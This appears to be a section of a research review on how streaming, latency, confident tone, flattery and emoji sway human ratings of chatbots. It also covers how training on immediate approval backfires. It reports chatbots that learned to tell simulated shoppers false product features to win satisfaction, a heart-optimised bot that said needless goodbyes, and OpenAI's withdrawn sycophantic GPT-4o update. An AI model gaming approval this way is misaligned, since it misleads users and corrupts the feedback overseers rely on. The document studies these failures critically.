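### Visible effort or easier reading

One explanation is that people give credit for work they can see. Chen and colleagues cite experiments from 2011 in which people valued simulated travel and dating websites more if the site showed its search while they waited, even though the results were identical. A visitor watching an answer appear gradually may similarly feel that the model has worked on it.

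Streamed text may also be easier to read because it arrives in small amounts, whereas readers tend to skim a full block. In a laboratory experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people rated the quality of AI-written texts highest when the words appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, although the effect was small.

Moving text may also attract attention. If visitors watched one answer appear and barely looked at the replay, they would have had few momentary reactions to the replay and might have called it superficial without reading much of it. Recording gaze or mouse movement could show how much of each answer they read.

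Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people prefer streamed text because it suggests more effort or because it is easier to read. All participants would see the same texts, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and half would be told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If that information weakens the preference, people were probably judging effort; if it doesn't, ease of reading is the more likely explanation. The researchers would also ask participants how likely a particular claim is to be true before asking for an overall verdict, to see whether delivery changes what people believe or only the reasons they give.

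None of these explanations requires a change in mood, and nobody measured how visitors felt. The study is therefore strong evidence that delivery affects votes but only indirect evidence for Schwarz and Clore's theory.

The replay penalty probably isn't just a preference for whichever answer finishes last, because when both answers were streamed, the slower one won no more often. The penalty also appeared when raters had no streamed answer for comparison. When both answers were streamed, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a streamed answer, and 1.4 points lower when both answers were replays.

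The experiment has other limits. Only repeated prompts could produce a replay, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for the random draw. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. The comparison of identical texts wasn't fully random, because each stored text had to appear as a new answer first. But the effect was about the same size among the 44 texts that were eligible for the draw every time they appeared. Replaying a text also simultaneously changed its speed, its movement and the time available to read it, so the data can't show which of these mattered.

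### Waiting for an answer

If watching a model write makes an answer seem better, a longer wait before the text appears might too. In the laboratory study *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each response from GPT-4o. The text then always streamed at the same speed. People used the chatbot for three writing or advice tasks, then rated its responses overall on seven-point scales.

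| Wait for the first word | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | Not significantly different from either |

The wait made no significant difference to ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trustworthiness, or to whether the responses met expectations. The differences in the table are only a quarter to a third of a point. The evidence is weaker for usefulness (p = 0.028) than for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007), and with seven ratings tested, one result near p = 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

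Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others suspected a technical fault, and the largest group said the delay hardly mattered. The same pause can therefore make a good or bad impression depending on what the reader thinks caused it, which fits Schwarz and Clore's account.

Chen and colleagues measured how long each answer took to reach its last word in 324,029 compar:IA conversations where both answers streamed. Busy servers sometimes slowed a model down for reasons unrelated to the question. When this doubled the time an answer took, its chance of winning changed by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points, so any benefit from waiting must be small.

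Longer waits did make people less likely to continue. On compar:IA, visitors asked a second question in 23% of these conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. In WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, people were also less likely to send another message after a slow reply. This effect doesn't show up in votes when both answers are slow, because the delay gives neither an advantage. However, stopping doesn't always mean someone is dissatisfied, since some people stop because they are satisfied with the answer.

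### Confident wording

Tone is part of the text, but it can affect judgements of accuracy much as delivery does. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used hidden instructions to make models respond either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Online workers then marked which kinds of error each response contained, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

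| Instruction to the model | Shortfall in the share of responses marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|
| Be cautious | 5.3 percentage points |
| None | 16.2 |
| Be assertive | 22.3 |

Workers missed factual errors in every condition, but missed the most when the wording was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. These results exclude refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction.

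However, the instructions changed more than tone, since cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Checking the true error rate accounts for the number of errors but not for how hard they are to find, and a model told to sound like an authority may make subtler mistakes. The researchers also acted as the experts themselves.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) isolates tone by changing only the words that signal certainty, such as "might", "likely" or "definitely", in explanations of an AI model's reasoning. The researchers assigned the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error, and checked that the changes didn't alter other features such as length. The paper also cites earlier findings that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers.

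### Flattery and warmth

Agreement and praise can also raise ratings. AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users excessively. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on ratings in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people read about a dispute in which most human judges had blamed the user, then saw an AI response that either sided with the user or didn't. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

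In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In the first, those responses contradicted the majority's moral judgement. This shows that siding with someone can raise a response's rating, although it isn't quite like preferring a factual error, because a majority can be wrong about a quarrel.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model. An ordinary version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version that prioritized accuracy still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic.

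Two hundred people then each talked with one of these versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also rated the accurate version lower for respect and trust. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary version, which already tended to agree with users.

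This pattern may also explain the 9% difference. Cheng and colleagues had checked that their sycophantic chatbot sided with users about as often as commercial models do. So in both studies, people gave lower ratings to an assistant that agreed with them less than chatbots usually do. Neither study shows that more flattery than usual raises ratings.

Too much flattery may backfire. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about 1,000 questionnaires from people who read responses to personal or work conflicts. The responses ranged from critical to neutral, mildly supportive and effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose with the level of support at first, then fell as the praise became excessive. Subtracting the same amount from every score to correct for flattery would therefore be wrong for both critical and effusive responses.

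Naveed and Fain's instructions changed agreement and warmth together, so either could be the cause. They also measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed, so their study can't show whether people would choose a less accurate answer to the same question. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that manner matters. People who rated a chatbot as more excited also tended to rate its information as better (a correlation of 0.26), while those who rated it as more obsequious tended to rate its information as worse (−0.27 and −0.33 in two analyses). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to perceived information quality. But the same people gave both ratings, so a general liking for the chatbot could have influenced both.

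A better test would give people four responses to the same question: warm and agreeing, warm and disagreeing, cool and agreeing, and cool and disagreeing. If the two warm responses get similar ratings, developers could make corrections more welcome by using a warmer tone.

Some people value agreement for reasons unrelated to information. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice. The choice could be a good guide to quality for someone who wanted company, but a developer would be misreading it if they used it to rank the quality of advice.

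### Cheerful tone and emoji on leaderboards

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Arena, then called LMArena, tried to measure how much tone affects its votes. An AI model sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The researchers then added tone and the number of emoji to the Bradley–Terry calculation, along with length and formatting.

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for style and tone lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok 3 and raised that of more restrained ones such as Claude 3.7. Emoji made almost no difference once the statistical model included tone. Length had a larger coefficient (0.238) than a very positive tone (0.029).

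Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them, and a polite reply wouldn't do what they asked.

The win rates can't show that tone caused the votes, because tone and correctness may be correlated. In LMArena's example of a negative response, a user asked how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The response scolded the user for mentioning that Sally was a girl, then answered seven instead of one. A voter could have rejected it for being rude or for being wrong.

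Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made a similar adjustment to about 137,000 votes from compar:IA. After allowing for length, other formatting and several features of the language, they found that a response with one standard deviation more emoji than its rival had 3.3% higher odds of winning. Between two equal models, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 50.8%. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 11%, which would bring the chance to 52.6%. They didn't adjust for tone, so the emoji figure may partly reflect cheerfulness.

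Visual style may matter most when people vote on a quick first impression. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when visitors voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. A varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, had similar effects in both cases (16.2% and 13.7%). But visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

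### Comfort as lay people and clinicians see it

When someone asks for comfort, a soothing tone is part of a good response, but it can hide other things the response does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

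The researchers distinguished three kinds of support: soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame. The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the ordinary one. But the friend version endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer alternative views, while the therapist version did the reverse.

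Ninety-four adults without clinical training then judged responses to 30 of the posts. They found the three versions about equally helpful, rating the ordinary version 2.73 on average, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also marked which kinds of support each response contained. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

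The lay raters therefore often missed endorsement even when a question asked them to look for it. The cases they missed were probably the clearer ones, since both trained annotators had noticed them. But the trained annotators also found endorsement hard to identify, with an agreement of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing.

The study shows that equal helpfulness ratings can hide differences that a clinician would want to know about. Whether those differences affect people later is a separate question from how the responses seem when someone reads them. The study doesn't show that the friend's responses did harm. Someone who has been treated badly may need to hear that they were right, and none of the raters was the person in distress.

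### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can remove the effect of delivery by showing every response in the same way. They could stream all text at one readable pace, but this slows down fast models. They could also show both responses together once both are complete, but raters then have to wait for the slower one and may ask fewer follow-up questions. With either method, the ratings don't reflect the service as people normally experience it. Evaluators could instead vary the delivery at random, record it and estimate its effect, as they can with the order of responses. This keeps more of the normal experience but requires more votes.

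Separate questions about accuracy and enjoyment let raters say that a response was pleasant but wrong. However, a rater's general impression can influence all their answers. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses written for a different prompt. Raters should have marked these down for relevance, but they also judged them less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. Using different people to rate accuracy and enjoyment would stop one person's enjoyment from directly affecting their accuracy score. This costs more, and accuracy raters would still read the same confident tone, so they need the knowledge or time to check the claims.

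Expert raters cost more still, and they may disagree, as the clinically trained annotators did about endorsement. Chi and colleagues found that two AI judges' endorsement ratings agreed moderately well with the annotators' average (0.63 and 0.65). AI judges could check far more responses, but they may miss the same problems as the models that wrote the responses.

Statistical adjustment needs no new ratings and is already routine. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that Arena's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025. But the adjustment can remove quality along with bias. If better models also use clearer headings or a kinder tone, subtracting the effect of these features penalises them for writing well.

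Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether their adjustments made the compar:IA ranking reflect models' ability more accurately. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But among 38 models that also had scores on a broad capability index, the ranking's correlation with that index fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone gave a correlation of 0.70, a change well within the margin of error. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

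An average adjustment may also fit few individual raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate how well strings of one to five emoji captured the emotion in a sentence. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, while another rater's scores hardly changed. When they compared only strings of equal length, the sixth-place model moved to first.

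Evaluators would have to change style while keeping content fixed to measure how style affects ratings. For example, they could rewrite every response in one plain tone and collect new ratings, but they would have to check that no fact or warning had changed. This could work well for questions about yeast or medicine, but rewriting a message of condolence this way would remove its tone, which is part of what raters are supposed to judge.

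## Immediate approval compared with judgement after use

Someone who has just read an answer about why their bread didn't rise can't yet know whether the next loaf will. That depends on whether the advice is right and what they do with it.

No method of recording or combining reactions can show how the advice will turn out, because raters can only predict it. An experienced baker may predict well, but the chatbot's wording can also change the prediction.

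Most research on this problem compares outcomes with ratings of finished responses or conversations, such as a thumbs-up, rather than with sentence-by-sentence reactions. The results are still relevant to sentence-by-sentence reactions, because a reader halfway through an answer knows no more about the outcome than one who has finished.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two estimates of what a conversation is worth to a user. **Foresight value** is the benefit the user should expect if their beliefs after the conversation are right. **Hindsight value** is the benefit expected by a separate predictor of outcomes, called a world model, whose view of the facts the conversation can't influence. In symbols:

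foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

The variable s is a possible state of the world, such as the yeast being dead, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The user thinks s has probability b(s | z), while the world model assigns it probability P(s). EU(s, z) is the expected benefit if s is true and the user acts as someone in state of mind z would. Both formulas add up the results for all possible states of the world.

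The user's state of mind affects both values because it affects what they do next. But only foresight value uses probabilities that depend on the user's state of mind, so a chatbot can raise foresight value just by making the user more optimistic.

Suppose a loaf that rises is worth +1 and one that fails is worth −1, and the reader will follow whichever answer they get. The probabilities are invented, and the world model is assumed to know the true chance of success:

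| Answer | Chance of success, according to the reader | Foresight value | True chance of success | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently recommends boiling water for the yeast | 90% | 0.8 | 5% | −0.9 |
| Cautiously recommends lukewarm water | 70% | 0.4 | 85% | 0.7 |

A rater who judges by foresight prefers the answer whose advice kills the yeast. Hindsight value is still an average over possible outcomes, so it differs from one person's judgement after use. About 15 in 100 people who follow the better answer will get a flat loaf and may rate the answer badly.

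### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task the customer had three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers collected training data as follows:

1. A customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two stores.
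2. The customer decides whether to buy anything.
3. In the hindsight version only, the customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which store gave better service, and this preference label is used for training.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, simulated these customers, predicted the outcomes and supplied the labels. The chatbots were smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

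The researchers measured utility by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying something suitable scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860 and a 4K one costs $1,010, a customer who needs 8K scores 1 for the first, 0.77 for the second and −1 for the third.

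The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. In PPO, the first training method, the chatbot keeps writing new responses for a reward model to score. In DPO, the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, feedback after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
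| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase gives a negative utility score, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. One chatbot told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the television's product information didn't specify the resolution. Liang and colleagues found that satisfaction also rose while utility fell for restaurants and courses.

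Feedback given after a simulated outcome made utility positive, but satisfaction was lower. An honest chatbot sometimes has to tell customers that no option has what they want.

### The same shopping task with people

To test whether people would make the same mistakes as simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and the chatbot's replies had been generated in advance.

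Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
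| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one served its customers much better. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility (p = 0.47). It did among similar people who answered the same question about the other chatbot (p = 0.0005).

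The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants shopped to meet a requirement the researchers had given them. They learned the outcome from a line on the screen rather than by using the product. The results are strong evidence that people can be satisfied with false product information, but weaker evidence about how ratings change after real use.

### Ratings revised two days later

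Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied real chatbot use with BITE, the browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation again after a related email arrived. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who rated 71 of them both times.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
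| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Trust was the only quality with a statistically significant change, and most of the trust ratings that changed went down. But with five qualities tested, there is about a 23% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 even if nothing has really changed, assuming the tests are independent.

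The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be very unlikely by chance if the changes were independent. But the p-value is 0.068, the value this kind of test gives when four people all lower their ratings. The researchers therefore seem to have tested one average per participant, so a few people may have determined each result.

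The study asked people to rate a conversation again only when there was a related email, so it can't separate the effect of using an answer from the effect of being asked twice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the results show little more than that people revise their ratings.

The interviews suggest why. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their rating of an answer's accuracy after reading several research papers. Both had checked the facts. Paying an expert rater to do this beforehand could reveal some of what people otherwise learn only after using an answer, but it is harder to tell whether a recipe makes a good meal without cooking it.

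### Approval and regret in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over a personal decision, for example by asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

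These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but the share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that didn't fit their own values. Some of these users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

This fits the idea that approval falls once people see the consequences, but it doesn't measure the fall, because the two groups of ratings came from different conversations and nobody rated the same one before and after acting. The comparison is also partly circular. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify the second group, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

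*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long randomised study, compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 percentage points more, but the benefit shrank with repeated use and psychosocial health didn't improve. People presumably reported their mood accurately, but their reports were a poor guide to the longer-term effect.

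### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Training on passage marks or on mouse and gaze data improved some ratings of finished responses, but those experiments didn't follow people who used the advice. Companies have also trained chatbots on their users' quick reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. A heart takes only a moment to give, but it is still a rating of the finished message.

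Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that were not trained to get hearts. The reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. Hearts also seemed to indicate satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week.

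Han and colleagues then used the reward model in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts, showing each to users for at least a million prompts:

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
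| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 1 heart per thousand messages to about 1.3. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, so it too predicts post-hoc ratings and doesn't measure whether anyone benefited from the responses.

The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

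The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The farewell was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but saying it earlier doesn't make a conversation go well.

The cheerful tone is a different problem from the needless goodbyes, because users did give more hearts to cheerful responses. A more accurate reward model might have stopped the goodbyes, but it would still have rewarded cheerfulness. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

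### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

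Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

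The user trial was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up will flatter them, and a trial that counts thumbs-up will make the new model look better. The testers' doubts were useful because they came from a different source.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the flattery was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

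### Why a good predictor can fail under optimisation

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The reason is that a correlation depends on which responses went into it. Suppose approval equals usefulness plus twice the amount of flattery, on invented scales:

| Response | Usefulness | Flattery | Approval |
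|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, poor | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary, fair | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Ordinary, good | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Written to win approval | 3 | 6 | 15 |

All the ordinary responses contain the same amount of flattery, so the differences in approval between them come entirely from usefulness. A developer who tested approval on these three would find that it perfectly predicted usefulness. Training then rewards anything that raises approval, and a unit of flattery raises it twice as much as a unit of usefulness. The chatbot starts producing responses unlike the ones in the test, and approval no longer predicts usefulness in the same way.

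The same reasoning applies to the 0.95 correlation at Meta, which came from chatbots that hadn't been trained to get heart reactions. The correlation was also with hearts, not helpfulness. The reward model's prediction that hearts would increase was correct even after training, but the helpfulness score fell.

Stronger optimisation should make the problem worse. In the shopping task, utility fell further with PPO than with DPO. PPO lets the chatbot try new responses throughout training, which gives it more chances to find ones that please customers without helping them. The two methods also differ in other ways, which may contribute to the gap.

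The failure isn't inevitable. With a low weight on hearts, Han and colleagues' chatbot lost only about 4% of its helpfulness score and didn't say goodbye repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Choosing from more responses didn't substantially change the share that encouraged such reliance. The preference model didn't reliably protect against these responses, but it didn't favour them as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest.

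### What judgement after use gets wrong

Judgements after use are much scarcer than immediate ratings, though developers might prefer to wait for them if a bad answer can easily win immediate approval. BITE produced 71 follow-up ratings from eight people in two weeks, while Arena has collected tens of millions of votes. Judgements after use can also come too late, because someone who asks about a career change may not know for years whether the advice was good, and by then the chatbot will be obsolete.

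Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose 70% of loaves rise with good advice and 60% with poor advice. One successful loaf raises the chance that the advice was good from 50% to only 54%. Researchers would need about 350 bakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An expert who knows how yeast works could tell the good advice from the poor by reading it.

People may also credit advice for improvements that would have happened anyway. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Without that comparison,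 anyone who felt better after following the advice might have concluded that it worked. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, so researchers who plan for it can collect later judgements on a large scale.

Memory adds further errors. A person who rates an old conversation may judge it largely by its end and its most intense moment, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, may also lead them to blame a chatbot for failing to foresee something nobody could have foreseen. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell hindsight bias from better judgement in their data.

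Acting on advice can change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to move to Lyon may later be glad they did, but they might have been equally glad if they had moved to Lille. Their later judgement is sincere, but it doesn't show that the advice was better than the alternative.

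Users never notice some harms. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and often acted on them. Most expressed continued belief instead of regret, and conversations with signs of such beliefs received more thumbs-up than average. Waiting longer for a rating helps only if the person eventually finds out they were wrong.

People also rarely find out about better options they missed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so even in hindsight they had no reason to complain. The purchase's utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81, because the $770 model would also have met the requirement.

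### When a model predicts the outcome

Simulation avoids the wait and can reveal the options a customer didn't choose. Liang and colleagues tested a version that gave simulated customers full information, which would show them the cheaper dishwasher. A simulation can also run the same advice many times, so one lucky result matters less.

It also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from ignoring everything after step N when comparing the utility of two chatbots:

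error ≤ γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

Here R is the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the utilities can differ by at most 10. Stopping after step 10 can distort that difference by up to 3.1, and stopping after step 50 by less than 0.05. This limit covers the error from leaving out later consequences, and assumes that the earlier ones are counted correctly.

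How accurately a simulator predicts results depends on the task. In the shopping experiment, it had to determine whether a product had a certain feature, and the answer was in a table. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training, utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. A simulator has no such table when it predicts the results of changing careers or confronting a relative.

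The simulated customer also has to react as people do. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%, and the majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is safer than a rater's prediction, because the chatbot can't persuade the simulator to predict a better outcome. This removes the incentive to mislead within a conversation. But the chatbot can still learn to make more of the recommendations that the simulator overrates. If the simulator and the chatbot are the same model, they probably share many errors. For example, if that model treats yeast as able to survive boiling water, the simulated loaf will rise, the simulated baker will rate the advice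 highly, and training will reinforce the mistake. Developers could look for such errors by having some people follow the advice and comparing their results with the simulated ones.
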